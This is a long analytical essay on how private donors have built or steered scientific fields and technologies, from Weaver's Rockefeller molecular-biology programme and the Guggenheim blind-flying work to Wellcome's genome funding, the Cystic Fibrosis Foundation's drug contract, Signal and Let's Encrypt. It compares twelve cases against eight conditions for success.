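In the 1920s the Rockefeller charities mostly gave universities money for buildings and endowment, and let them decide what to study. *The Management of Science* (Kohler 1976), a history based on the foundation's archives, puts the charities' spending on the natural and medical sciences at $45 million between 1913 and 1933, with only a tiny fraction going directly to research. The trustees feared that choosing individual scientists would look like dictating to science. But American universities were growing so fast that a foundation with a fixed endowment could no longer influence them all, so it had to concentrate its giving if it wanted to keep its influence.

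Weaver, a mathematician with no training in biology, thought biologists had some of the most important questions in science and physicists had better tools for answering them. He usually paired a physicist or chemist who had a new technique with a biologist who had a problem it might solve, and paid them to work together. The grants averaged about $6,700 a year and usually lasted three years, and the universities covered the overheads. By the end of 1934 Weaver had chosen 39 of these projects, which at the average grant would have cost about $260,000 a year in total.

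Much of the money went to a few techniques. One was tagging molecules with isotopes, heavier or radioactive versions of ordinary atoms. A biochemist could feed tagged food to an animal and find out where the atoms went. Weaver funded this work at Columbia University and in Copenhagen, where his grantees included the physicist Niels Bohr. In Uppsala he supported The Svedberg's ultracentrifuge, a machine that spins a solution so fast that large molecules sink through it, letting a chemist work out their weight. He also backed X-ray crystallography, in which the pattern of rays scattered by a crystal reveals how its atoms are arranged.

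Only a few laboratories had these machines at first, and often only their builders could run them. Rheinberger (2012), in *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology*, points out that scientists therefore had to travel to the instruments. The foundation paid for young Europeans to spend a year in a leading laboratory abroad, and for international meetings where specialists could compare results. The fellowships made the instruments more useful because scientists could go home knowing techniques that no published paper fully explained. This dependence on personal training lasted until the late 1950s.

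Weaver had to defend the programme from the start. The trustees reviewed it in 1934, when the foundation's income was falling, and one of them wanted to spend much of the money on studying crime instead. Simon Flexner, who directed the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, objected that scientists would choose topics to please the foundation. He also thought it odd for mathematicians and physicists to have so much power over biology. David Edsall, the dean of Harvard's medical school, favoured going ahead cautiously and expected important results to take a few decades, which was about right. The programme survived largely because Raymond Fosdick, the trustee who led the review and later became the foundation's president, believed in it. Weaver admitted in 1936 that a considerable part of the money had increased the amount of research without changing its character.

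Weaver's focus on molecular biology was partly imposed on him. His first plan, in 1932, also covered the earth, the atmosphere, mathematics and psychology. The foundation's president cut most of this, and the Depression made it hard to restore. Kohler thinks the cuts helped Weaver by removing distractions. *Turning Risk Appetite Into Impact* (2026), an essay in the research-history newsletter FreakTakes, makes Weaver's strategy sound bolder than it was. It argues that the OpenAI Foundation should copy him, says that he put about 80% of his budget into molecular biology for two decades, and sums up his method as "true specialization in an extremely young field".

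Weaver preferred biochemistry, genetics and cell physiology to younger fields. All three already had good laboratories, a supply of recruits and a record of success. In 1938 he described biophysics as an orphan subject that young physicists hesitated to enter because it offered so few permanent jobs. Creating more would have meant endowing professorships and building laboratories, which the foundation was unwilling to do. Weaver therefore did only part of what field-builders usually do. He paid for research and training, but mostly relied on existing departments to employ the scientists.

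### Fifteen winners out of eighteen

The best-known evidence for Weaver's success is a count of Nobel prizes. According to a FreakTakes essay, 18 had gone to molecular biology by 1965, and the foundation had funded 15 of the winners, on average about two decades before the prize. The essay doesn't list the winners or give a source, and it isn't obvious which prizes belong to molecular biology. Even if the count is accurate, it doesn't show that the foundation caused the discoveries.

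The main difficulty is that the foundation funded so much of the field. CSPO's *Science Spawned by Foundations*, a history from an American science-policy centre, calls it "the Main Event in basic biology" before the Second World War. If it had supported 80% of the good laboratories without affecting what they discovered, about 14 of the 18 winners would still have had Rockefeller money. The count is informative only if we also know what share of similar scientists who did not win had Rockefeller money.

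Weaver's staff also looked for the ablest people. If they judged talent well, they would have picked many winners even if the money made no difference. Otto Warburg, a German biochemist, is an extreme case. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller's Other Pipeline* lists him among Rockefeller-funded Nobel laureates, but he won the 1931 prize for a discovery he had already made when the foundation paid for his new institute in 1930. The long average gap in the newsletter's count suggests that most of its 15 winners were not like Warburg. But a promising young scientist could often have found another patron, or done the same work more slowly without one.

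The count also omits failures, such as Weaver's support for research on radiation that dividing cells supposedly gave off. A better test would compare the scientists he funded with those he nearly funded but turned down.

### What the historians disagree about

In 1982 the historian Pnina Abir-Am challenged the standard account of Weaver in the journal *Social Studies of Science*. According to García Deister's summary in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (2011), Abir-Am held that the foundation sped up the spread of molecular methods through the life sciences but did not directly build molecular biology as a discipline. John Fuerst, Ditta Bartels and Edward Yoxen were among those who replied in the same journal in 1984, and Abir-Am answered them. CSPO notes that some historians also think the foundation did harm by concentrating power unfairly and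 failing to sustain promising lines of research.

Much of the dispute depends on what counts as molecular biology. Weaver's programme was close to the centre of the field from 1933 if the term means using physical instruments to study the large molecules in living things. But if it means the science of how genes store and use information, most of the famous discoveries came after the programme ended in 1951. James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, and other scientists deciphered the genetic code in the early 1960s.

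Even on the narrower definition, the foundation did a good deal to help the field begin. It was the main early funder of the Cambridge laboratory where Watson and Crick worked. Max Delbrück, a physicist who became a leader of the new genetics, came to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) on a Rockefeller fellowship. The foundation also supported George Beadle and Edward Tatum, who showed how genes control chemical reactions in cells. Abir-Am seems right that this support did not amount to founding a discipline, but a donor could reasonably be satisfied with funding so many of its founders.

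The historians also disagree about what the foundation wanted. Kay (1993), in *The Molecular Vision of Life*, argues that leading scientists and their sponsors deliberately steered biology towards a shared vision of science and society. Weaver's papers give her some support. In 1934 he asked the trustees whether genetics might allow people to "breed, in the future, superior men", and whether science could make human behaviour more rational. If Kay is right, the foundation deserves more of both the credit and the blame, and it is hard to argue that it barely influenced biology.

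Weaver did not get the science of human behaviour he had described to the trustees. García Deister argues that anyone who rejects the foundation's central role must also stop seeing molecular biology as a field organised around problems chosen in advance. A donor who pays for a field can influence its methods and people much more easily than its discoveries.

Biologists would probably have taken up the tools of physics without Weaver, but later. The idea was already common when he arrived. Geneticists and embryologists were promoting it, and some physicists were looking for new problems because the public blamed their subject for the Depression. In 1930, Weaver's predecessors had funded X-ray work by Linus Pauling, the chemist who became one of Weaver's most successful grantees. The Nazis also drove many talented scientists into British and American laboratories, although the foundation helped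 some of them settle there. But *A report on scientific branch creation* describes scientists who still considered a move into molecular biology a gamble in the mid-1940s, so other funders were probably not eager to take Weaver's place in 1933.

After the war, the US government began to fund medical research on a much larger scale. The Rockefeller Archive Center says that the field's rapid progress attracted this money, and credits Weaver with planning the foundation's exit. CSPO says that federal money pushed the foundation aside, against Weaver's wishes. If the government would have funded this kind of biology anyway, the foundation brought it forward by at most about fifteen years, and probably by much less, since scientists in Europe and America had already begun the work and would have found some money for it.

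Scientists first combined DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, two decades after the foundation had left the field, and the foundation had little say over how companies then used the technology. When it wanted a particular use, it built a second, much narrower field. In 1984, when it began the rice programme that later produced Golden Rice, nobody had mapped rice DNA or shown that new genes could be put into the plant. Its grantees had done both by 1990, in some cases after the foundation had persuaded reluctant laboratories to work on rice. More than 700 scientists from about 30 countries eventually took part. This was a clearer case of steering than Weaver's, because the general science already existed and the foundation could direct it to a crop that most researchers had ignored.

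### Engineers and airmen

The Guggenheims built a field in much less time. Daniel Guggenheim, whose family had made its fortune in mining, gave New York University $500,000 in June 1925 for a school of aeronautics. The school opened a year later with a wind tunnel and 57 students, according to HistoryNet. In January 1926, Guggenheim announced the Daniel Guggenheim Fund for the Promotion of Aeronautics in a letter to Herbert Hoover, then the US Secretary of Commerce. His son Harry ran the fund, which gave away about $3 million before it closed in 1930.

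The two men wanted aviation to become a passenger business and thought this depended on convincing people that flying was safe. Training engineers was the largest expense. Eberhardt and Komerath, in *The Guggenheim Schools of Aeronautics*, put the family's gifts to university aviation programmes at more than $2.6 million between 1925 and 1930. If that includes the first gift to New York, about 70% of the fund's own money went to universities. Like Weaver, the Guggenheims preferred to build on existing work, and after New York they chose universities that already had small aeronautics programmes, including Stanford, Caltech and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

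The fund also tried to create work for the graduates. In 1927 it paid for Charles Lindbergh to tour the United States in the plane he had just flown across the Atlantic. It then tried to make flying in fog safer, since fog was probably the most serious danger pilots faced. A pilot who cannot see the ground or the horizon soon loses track of which way is up, so airlines could not keep to a timetable safely in bad weather.

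The fund set up a laboratory at Mitchel Field, an airfield on Long Island, to find out whether a pilot could fly by instruments alone. Its engineers fitted a biplane with an artificial horizon to show whether the plane was level, a gyroscope to show its heading, a much more precise altimeter, and a radio system to guide the plane back to the field. On 24 September 1929 the army pilot James Doolittle took off, flew and landed without seeing outside. A second pilot sat in the other cockpit in case something went wrong. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, says the new instruments soon became universal.

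The fund was only partly responsible for the flight. *First Blind Flight*, a proposal for a plaque from the engineering society IEEE, credits many organisations, including the Army Air Corps, the Department of Commerce and the companies Sperry and Kollsman, which made key instruments. All of them had their own reasons to want planes that could fly in fog. The fund's main contribution was to get them working on one aircraft in one place, which probably brought the flight forward by a few years at most.

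The Guggenheims planned from the start to stop once government and industry could take over. This was easier for them than it would have been for Weaver, because airlines had passengers to pay for what the engineers designed, while nobody could yet sell anything based on the structure of a protein.

### Friendly and hostile neighbours

Weaver and the Guggenheims used fairly ordinary methods, and Muehlhauser found that donors had tried most of them in the fields he studied. Workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres often help a field grow. The cases differ more in how people in neighbouring professions reacted than in the methods donors used.

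Bioethics succeeded partly because American doctors had not taken up its questions themselves. In the 1960s, heart transplants and scandals over medical experiments raised ethical questions that the doctors' association preferred to leave to each doctor's conscience. Philosophers and theologians began to work on these questions full-time, and donors funded institutes where they could do so. The Rockefeller Foundation supported the Hastings Center from its early days. The Kennedy Foundation paid for a second institute, at Georgetown University, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. When government commissions and courts wanted advice, these scholars had it ready.

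A 1972 survey found that none of the 94 American medical schools that replied required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of schools did. Their students learned the subject largely from a book by two bioethicists, because doctors had not written one. Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent $10 million to $20 million on bioethics up to the end of the 1970s. He suspects the field would have grown much more slowly without that money, but he isn't sure.

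European doctors faced the same new technology but kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists there had much less influence. This supports the idea that the gap mattered, but the American field also had more help from American donors, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. Whether the donors did good is also debatable. Early bioethicists tended to be more cautious than doctors about new treatments, which may have protected some patients and delayed help for others.

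Law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal rules, grew by winning over people already working in law. The legal scholar Henry Manne ran courses for law professors and judges, and by 1990 he had taught 40% of federal judges. The conservative Olin Foundation then paid for programmes at the most prestigious law schools, and other schools copied them to keep up. The Olin Foundation and similar foundations spent at least $4.45 million on this between 1985 and 1989. Muehlhauser warns that free-market ideas have an advantage most new fields lack, because they appeal to companies and rich people who can afford to promote them.

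Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology also had donors, but both fields stalled. Cryonics companies freeze people who have just died, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal, associated with the engineer Eric Drexler, for tiny machines that would build objects atom by atom. Supporters of both sought popular attention before they had done much technical work, and were dismissive of scientists in the closest established fields. Those scientists resented the publicity and pushed back. By one cryonicist's account, which may be biased, specialists in freezing living tissue kept cryonicists out of their professional societies and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. When the US government began spending heavily on nanotechnology, officials largely excluded Drexler and gave the money to more conventional chemistry and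 materials science.

Muehlhauser does not claim that hostility held these fields back. Nobody has revived a frozen person or built Drexler's machines, and scientists may have stayed away because they didn't believe it could be done. But the hostility must have made it harder to recruit people who could have found out whether it was possible. Weaver's programme also had powerful critics, some of whom likewise thought its promoters promised too much. His grants paid for the sceptics' colleagues to try the new instruments, and within a few years those colleagues had results to show them.

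## Have donors redirected a technology that companies were already racing to build?

Drug companies avoided the contraceptive pill until Katharine McCormick had paid for the early trials, and nobody was competing with the Rockefeller Foundation to breed wheat for Mexico. Steering a technology is harder when companies are already developing it, because they usually have more money than the donor and will develop whatever earns them most. The Wellcome Trust, a very large British medical charity, faced this problem in May 1998, when a new company announced that it would sequence the human genome and sell access to the results.

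### The genome race

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a 15-year, $3 billion plan to read the full sequence of human DNA. Wellcome and the US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH) together paid for 90% of the human sequencing, according to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018), a history of how the project shared its data.

Two years before the company appeared, Wellcome had helped to settle who could use the data. In February 1996 it sponsored a meeting of the project's leading scientists in Bermuda. John Sulston, who ran the Wellcome-funded Sanger Centre near Cambridge, and Robert Waterston, of Washington University in St Louis, had found while working together on a worm's DNA that laboratories caught more errors and duplicated less work if they shared unfinished data. At the end of the meeting Sulston wrote a rule on a whiteboard that large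 laboratories would release every stretch of human DNA longer than 1,000 letters automatically, preferably each day, and send finished sequence to public databases at once. The American agencies' previous rule had allowed six months.

Daily release also made genes harder to patent, because an inventor generally can't patent something that is already public. Several companies were trying to patent gene fragments without knowing what the genes did. American law gave inventors a year after publication to apply for a patent, but many other countries gave them no such period, so officials in Germany and Japan worried that daily release would also stop their own companies from patenting real inventions.

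Some scientists disliked the rule. Maynard Olson, a geneticist who favoured open data, boycotted the meeting and thought a laboratory needed more than 24 hours just to find out whether its machines were working. Craig Venter, who ran a private research institute, made a similar argument in *Science*. Attendees approved the rule by a show of hands, but most of those who voted for it could not bind their funders.

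The rule took hold because the two main funders wrote it into their grants. Wellcome did so in 1996, and in April that year the NIH adopted a looser version for its pilot projects. Germany had promised a group of drug companies three months of privileged access to its data, but dropped the promise for its human sequencing laboratories after American officials warned that keeping it would put Germany outside the project. Compliance was still patchy, and in 1997 some laboratories released data only once a quarter. The policy cost its backers almost nothing, since they were already paying for the work.

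Venter's new company was more expensive to counter. He and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer planned to invest $200 million over three years and run 230 fast new machines, according to BioWorld, a biotechnology news service. The company, soon named Celera, would sell the data and patent some of the genes. Wellcome responded the next day. Under the terms in Sanger Institute's *Wellcome Trust Announces Major Increase in Human Genome Sequencing* (1998), the Sanger Centre would sequence a third of the genome instead of a sixth, and Wellcome would add £110 million over seven years, bringing its total to £205 million. Wellcome also threatened to challenge any patent based on sequence alone.

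The extra money was worth nearly $180 million, not far short of Celera's whole planned investment, though Wellcome spread it over more than twice as long. Very few donors could have given that much. The extra money may not all have been a response to Celera. yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?* notes that Wellcome was already considering a request from the Sanger Centre for money to go faster. Celera's announcement probably affected the timing and the threat about patents more than the decision to spend.

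Wellcome's political influence may have mattered as much as its money. In 1998, officials at the US Department of Energy, which funded part of the project, considered working with Celera. Maxson Jones et al. report that the plan came to nothing once Wellcome's leaders found out. If a major public funder had joined Celera, other funders would have found it harder to insist on daily release.

By 1998 the public project had produced only about 10% of the human sequence. It brought its finishing date forward from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft much sooner. Russo, in *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing*, reports that Waterston later attributed the acceleration to better machines and Celera. Governments paid for much of the acceleration. In the first months of 1999 the NIH's genome institute awarded $81.6 million to three American laboratories, while Wellcome promised the Sanger Centre about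 $77 million for the coming year, according to Progress Educational Trust, a British genetics charity.

In March 2000 the American and British governments declared that the public project's data would stay free. On 26 June the public project and Celera announced their drafts together. Walgate's *Public or private?* reports that the public project had covered 97% of the genome and sequenced 87%, but that only 24% had reached the intended accuracy. Both sides published in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, and the public project continued until April 2003.

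The joint announcement made the race look like a draw, which was enough for Wellcome because Celera could charge for a gene only until the public project released the same one. Celera's customers were paying for early access, and Venter said they knew the data would be free within two years.

Some large companies also wanted the raw data to be free. The American drug company Merck feared that broad patents on gene fragments would force it to get permission from many owners before it could work on a disease. In 1994 it announced that it would pay Waterston's laboratory to sequence fragments and put them in a public database within 48 hours. By August 1995 the laboratory had released about 163,000 sequences. Merck sold drugs, not data, so it gained from cheaper data. Wellcome was therefore opposing one way of making money from the genome, and free data helped companies that hoped to profit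 in other ways.

### What private control cost

In *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (2012), the economist Heidi Williams measured the effects of Celera's terms by studying the 1,682 genes that Celera had sequenced by 2001 and the public project had not. These were about 6% of the 27,882 known genes. Anyone could view Celera's data for free, and academics could use it for non-commercial research. Nobody could redistribute it, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on it had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access. The terms ended for each gene when the public project sequenced it, in 2002 or 2003.

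Williams first compared Celera's genes with those the public project sequenced in 2001. By 2009 the average Celera gene had 1.2 publications linking it to a disease or other trait, and the average public gene had 2.1. Laboratories offered a diagnostic test based on about 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the public ones. But the public project had looked for genes of known medical value, so Celera's may have been less interesting to begin with. When Williams allowed for how much scientists had published about each gene before 2001, the gap shrank to between 20 and 30%.

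She then followed individual genes over time. Scientists published more about a gene each year after it became public, and were more likely to know of a trait it affected. A gene's medical value doesn't change when a company loses control of it, so this comparison avoids most of the problem with the first comparison.

For her last test she used only Celera's genes. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and she found no sign that it had picked the more promising ones first. Research on the two groups soon ran at the same pace, but scientists' knowledge of the genes that Celera had held for the extra year stayed about a year behind. Overall, she estimates that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%.

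This is much better evidence than historians have for most of the famous cases, because the genes that went public sooner show reasonably well what would have happened to the rest. But it may overstate the total harm. If scientists put off by Celera's terms worked on free genes instead, the comparison would show a loss even if total research had not fallen.

Williams did not judge whether Celera's arrival was good or bad overall, since it may have hastened the sequencing of every gene. Her figures allow a crude estimate. If each year under Celera's terms delayed research on a gene by a year, the 1,682 genes were delayed by about 1.4 years each on average, or one month when averaged over all known genes. The public project brought its finishing date forward by two years, partly because of Celera. On these numbers, the benefit of the competition far outweighed the harm from the terms.

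But the harm was small, because Celera's terms covered so few of the genes and the public project ended those terms within about two years. If Celera had held half of all genes for four years, the same calculation would give a delay of two years. It is harder to say how much of the difference was due to Wellcome. Wellcome paid for about a third of the sequencing, and the NIH would presumably have continued without it, though some members of Congress might have asked why taxpayers should pay for something a company had promised to do. Wellcome made it much more likely that the public project would keep up, but Wellcome could not have matched Celera without the American government.

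### Paying a company to look for a drug

The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, an American patients' charity, by contrast had trouble getting companies interested at all. Cystic fibrosis is an inherited disease in which a faulty protein fails to let chloride pass in and out of cells normally. Thick mucus builds up in the lungs and eventually kills many patients. Only about 30,000 Americans have the disease, and Citeline's *The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation* describes the foundation's years of struggle to attract companies to such a small market. The foundation had mostly given small grants to universities, which could study the protein but were not equipped to develop a drug.

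In 1998 the foundation paid Aurora Biosciences, a San Diego company, to find out whether its machines could help. Aurora specialised in automated screening, in which robots add a different chemical to each of many small cell samples, and instruments record any change. A chemical that makes cells with the faulty protein move more chloride is a possible starting point for a drug. Chemists then modify it to make it stronger and safer.

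The trial went well enough for the foundation and Aurora to sign a five-year contract in May 2000. Bioprocess Online's *Aurora Biosciences Receives Funding from the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation* (2000) calls it the largest drug-discovery contract that a voluntary health organisation had ever awarded. Aurora was to produce two or three drug candidates. The foundation would pay about $30 million for research and early results, and up to $16.9 million more if the drugs did well in later stages.

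Vertex, a larger drug company, bought Aurora in 2001 for about $592 million in shares, nearly twenty times the value of the foundation's contract. Vertex wanted Aurora's screening technology for many diseases and could easily have lost interest in this one. The foundation kept funding the work, adding $21 million in 2004, then $22 million for a second type of drug, and in 2006 $13.3 million for a promising compound called VX-770. Robert Beall, the foundation's president, told Bioscience Technology (2004) that the payments were "all milestone-based", so Vertex had to show progress to earn them. Vertex kept the rights to whatever it found, and the foundation would receive a share of the sales.

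VX-770 became ivacaftor, which American regulators approved in 2012 under the name Kalydeco. It was the first drug to treat the underlying fault and not just its effects, though at first it suited only the small minority of patients with particular mutations. By 2014 the foundation had committed $150 million to Vertex's research, according to BioCentury's *CF Foundation sells royalty rights for $3.3B* (2014). That November it sold its royalty rights to Royalty Pharma, a company that buys such rights, for $3.3 billion, 22 times what it had committed. In 2020 it sold its remaining rights for $575 million and a possible further $75 million. The Pharma Letter's *Royalty Pharma pays $3.3 billion for CFF royalty rights to Kalydeco* (2014) reports that the first sale was believed to be the largest financial return a disease charity had ever made.

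The case for crediting the foundation is strong. Companies had passed up the disease for years, Aurora began work because the foundation paid it to, and the payments kept the project going under a new owner. But the foundation claimed more than this when it announced the sale, linking its funding of companies to a doubling of patients' life expectancy over 30 years (Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, 2014). Ivacaftor had been on sale for less than three of those years, so most of the improvement must have come from earlier drugs and better care.

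Ivacaftor's price caused the most controversy. Vertex charged around $300,000 a year for each American patient. Critics, including some doctors who treated the disease, objected that a charity had helped develop a drug that many health systems could hardly afford. The foundation's royalty made this more awkward, because the foundation earned more if Vertex charged more. BioCentury's *Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, Royalty Pharma deal* (2014) describes the royalty as a percentage of sales that rose from single digits to the low teens or just below. The foundation argued that Vertex set the price, that the foundation's money stopped companies from ignoring a rare disease, and that it put its royalties back into the search for a cure.

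Both sides have a point. The high price is a large part of why the disease attracted a company. If all 30,000 American patients took a drug at $300,000 a year, it would bring in $9 billion a year, but at $10,000 it would bring in only $300 million. A donor who wants companies to take over the cost of development has to let them profit. But in 2000, when Aurora had few other reasons to work on the disease, the foundation could have used its bargaining power to seek a limit on the price in return for a smaller royalty. That would have left it with less money for later research, and perhaps no company would have signed.

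### Encryption that companies could adopt for free

The donors who supported encryption spent much less than Wellcome and had no contracts with the companies they influenced. They paid for designs that anyone could use, and some of the world's largest companies adopted them.

The Signal protocol is a method of *end-to-end encryption*, in which the sender's phone scrambles a message and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it, so the company that carries the message can't read it. The phones keep changing the keys they use, so a thief who steals one key can't unlock the whole conversation. A small team led by the programmer Moxie Marlinspike developed the protocol with grants from private foundations and from the Open Technology Fund, which the US government finances to help people get around censorship. WhatsApp finished adding the protocol to its service in April 2016, when WhatsApp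 had about a billion users and Signal's own app had a tiny fraction of that number.

WhatsApp didn't have to design its own encryption, which is easy to get wrong. The Signal team had already published a design that outside experts could check, and the team helped WhatsApp install it. Adopting encryption was also good for WhatsApp's reputation at the time, because Edward Snowden's disclosures of mass surveillance in 2013 had made people suspicious of American technology companies. A company that read users' messages to choose advertisements would have had much more to lose, but WhatsApp didn't do this, so it gave up little income.

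Large companies could add this kind of encryption without a donor's help, as Apple did with iMessage in 2011. So WhatsApp's users would probably have got encryption without the grants, but somewhat later and with a worse design. WhatsApp also did not adopt the Signal team's goal of storing almost nothing about users. It can still record who contacts whom and when.

Some accounts of the funding give too much weight to later donations. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American group that supports journalists, began collecting tax-deductible gifts for Signal in 2016 and helped it raise "millions of dollars". The money helped keep Signal's own app running, but most of it must have arrived too late to influence WhatsApp's decision, which brought encryption to a billion people.

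Let's Encrypt did something similar for websites. A browser can encrypt its connection to a website using HTTPS, but the website first needs a certificate to prove its identity. The organisations that issue certificates mostly charged for them. In 2015 the five largest sellers asked an average of $178 a year for one website, according to *Let's Encrypt*, an account by the project's founders (Aas, Barnes and colleagues). Installing a certificate often took more than an hour, and website owners let about a fifth of them expire. More than half of all page visits were still unencrypted.

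In 2012 a group at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights charity, was working on automatic certificates. A second group, at Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, was working on free ones. The two groups began working together in 2013. Their software lets a website's server request a certificate without human help. Let's Encrypt sends the server a random code, which the server puts at an agreed address on the site. If Let's Encrypt finds the code there, it issues the certificate, because only somebody who controls the site could have put it there. The certificates last only 90 days, which encourages owners to let the software renew them.

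The founders still needed browsers to trust certificates from a new issuer, which could have taken years. They looked into buying an established issuer's trusted credentials, at an estimated $1 million to $8 million. IdenTrust, an existing issuer, then agreed to vouch for their certificates, and Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015. By January 2019 it had issued 538 million certificates and had more in use than all its competitors combined. It spent about $3 million in 2018, which would have bought roughly 17,000 certificates at the old average price.

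Corporate sponsors provided 83% of Let's Encrypt's funding in 2018, grants and major gifts 14%, and individuals 3%. The first large commitments, in late 2014, came from the technology companies Akamai and Cisco, and from Mozilla and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Later sponsors included Facebook, Google and the web-hosting company OVH. Donors and non-profits provided the idea, some of the engineers and an owner that did not need to make a profit, while companies paid most of the running costs.

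The companies had good reasons to pay. Internet providers could insert their own advertisements into unencrypted pages, which hurt anyone who ran a website or sold advertising on one. Hosting companies could offer their customers encryption without explaining certificates to them. Trail of Bits' *Let's Encrypt the Internet* (2016), which announced the small security firm's own support, says that expensive certificates were holding back security across the web. A company the size of Google could easily afford a share of $3 million a year to remove that obstacle.

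The share of page visits that used HTTPS roughly doubled in the four years after the launch, to between 72 and 95% depending on the type of device and other factors. Let's Encrypt was only partly responsible, because Google was also pushing websites towards HTTPS through its search rankings and warnings in Chrome. Many of the busiest sites continued to use other issuers, and in 2019 Let's Encrypt was only the fourth most common issuer in a count of connections made by test users of Firefox. It made the most difference to small sites whose owners would not have paid for a certificate. The large certificate sellers therefore lost less business than one might expect, and their prices in 2019 were the same as in 2015 or higher.

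## What conditions made these donors effective?

Let's Encrypt cost its donors little because browsers, servers and encryption already existed, and because companies such as Google paid most of the bill. Katharine McCormick and the Rockefeller Foundation also built on work that others had paid for, and left others to pay for the spread. Eight conditions turn up often in the successful cases:

1. *Neglect.* Companies and governments had left feasible work unfunded, for example because it was unprofitable or bad for their reputations.
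2. *Groundwork.* Somebody else had already paid for the expensive part, so the missing step was cheap.
3. *A ready team.* A capable person or laboratory could start at once.
4. *Independence.* The donor could decide alone and stay for years.
5. *An adopter.* Somebody richer than the donor was willing to take over the cost.
6. *Early results.* People could see and check within a few years whether the work was succeeding.
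7. *Momentum.* Each adoption made the next one easier or the last one harder to undo, through seed that farmers could share, permanent institutes, technical standards or law.
8. *Weak opposition.* Nobody powerful wanted a different direction, or the donor could change what they wanted.

The table compares twelve cases against these conditions. The first nine achieved most of what the donor wanted, and the last three fell well short. Many of the marks are debatable.

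| Case | Neglect | Groundwork | Ready team | Independence | Adopter | Early results | Momentum | Weak opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican wheat | Met | Met | Partly: the foundation had to hire one | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Asian rice | Partly: others were breeding rice | Partly: dwarf rice existed, but the institute cost millions | Partly: experienced staff, new institute | Partly: two foundations shared control | Met | Met | Met | Met |
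| Contraceptive pill | Met | Met | Met | Met | Partly: Searle hesitated for years | Partly: doctors learned of blood clots late | Met | Partly: many states restricted contraceptives |
| Molecular biology | Partly: some scientists had already begun | Partly: instruments were scarce | Met | Met | Partly: large government funding came after the war | Partly: the main discoveries took decades | Met | Met |
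| Blind flying | Partly: the army and companies also wanted it | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Open genome data | Not met: governments already funded it | Partly: keeping up with Celera was expensive | Met | Partly: Wellcome needed the US government | Met | Met | Met | Partly: Celera sold data, but Merck wanted it free |
| Cystic fibrosis drug | Met | Partly: screening machines existed, but no drug | Met | Met | Partly: the foundation had to keep paying Vertex | Partly: the drug took 12 years | Met | Met |
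| Signal protocol | Partly: Apple already encrypted iMessage | Met | Met | Partly: a US government fund also paid | Met | Met | Partly: WhatsApp could reverse its decision | Met |
| Let's Encrypt | Met | Met | Met | Partly: companies supplied most of the money | Met | Met | Met | Partly: certificate sellers had sales to lose |
| Mexican corn | Met | Partly: small farms lacked credit and advice | Partly: the foundation had to hire one | Met | Not met: the government favoured large farms | Partly: advisers saw only in 1962 how little peasants had gained | Partly: farmers could not resow hybrids | Partly: large landowners had political influence |
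| AGRA in Africa | Partly: governments already funded farm research | Not met: little irrigation and many different crops | Partly: many breeders were still in training | Partly: two foundations shared control | Partly: governments subsidised seed but built few canals | Partly: weather and war also affected harvests | Partly: subsidies supported much of the demand | Met |
| Golden Rice | Met | Not met: years of breeding and approvals remained | Met | Met | Not met: farmers gained no extra harvest | Partly: a clear laboratory result, but distant health benefits | Partly: farmers could resow it but had little reason to | Not met: opponents won in court |

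### Which conditions look necessary

A small donor seems to need both groundwork and an adopter, partly because the full cost of a technology includes the early science, the missing step and the spread. If a donor can afford only the missing step, somebody else must pay for the rest. AGRA, for example, could pay to breed and sell seed but not to irrigate Africa. All nine successes had at least some of both conditions, while Golden Rice had neither.

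A donor can start before the technology has an adopter, but needs a plausible reason to think that one will appear before the money runs out. When McCormick wrote her first cheque, no company would admit to wanting a contraceptive, and in 1933 Warren Weaver could not have known how much the US government would later spend on biology. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation paid its adopter to stay interested.

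Neglect by other funders seems to matter more for how much credit a donor deserves than for whether the technology succeeds. Mexican corn and Golden Rice were both neglected and both disappointed, while Wellcome succeeded in a field with many other funders. When others are already doing the work, they might have succeeded without the donor. This makes the case for crediting McCormick stronger than the case for the Guggenheims, whose partners in blind flying had their own reasons to attempt it. Neglect can also be a sign that an idea won't work, as it may have been for cryonics and molecular nanotechnology.

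A patient donor can start before a team is in place, although having one ready saves time. The Rockefeller Foundation decided to work in Mexico before it had hired the people to do it. Donors still have good reason to prefer proven scientists. Coefficient Giving reports that past performance is one of the most consistent predictors of results in its own grants. It cites the protein designer David Baker, who was already a leader in his field when it first made a large grant to his laboratory in 2017 and who shared a Nobel Prize in 2024.

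Early results also help, but they aren't essential. They gave Searle a reason to enter a business it disliked, and they let Borlaug see which plants to keep. Weaver kept his programme going for years without major discoveries, though he had to defend it to the trustees after only two years. Quick results can mislead, too. McCormick's researchers soon learned that the pill prevented pregnancy, but they weren't looking carefully for the harm it did.

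Opponents' power to block a technology mattered more than how strongly they objected to it. Catholic politicians could frighten the NIH, but they couldn't stop Katharine McCormick from privately funding research on the contraceptive pill or the FDA from approving it. Golden Rice needed government permits, which its opponents persuaded a court to revoke. Weak opposition isn't enough by itself, since AGRA had no opponent able to stop it and still missed its targets.

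Momentum is the hardest condition to judge because it is partly a result of success. Any technology that millions of people use has suppliers, trained staff and habits that support it. A donor can look for signs of momentum in advance, such as whether a farmer can resow the seed or whether a server renews its certificate automatically, but much of it becomes clear only after the technology has spread.

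### What twelve cases can't prove

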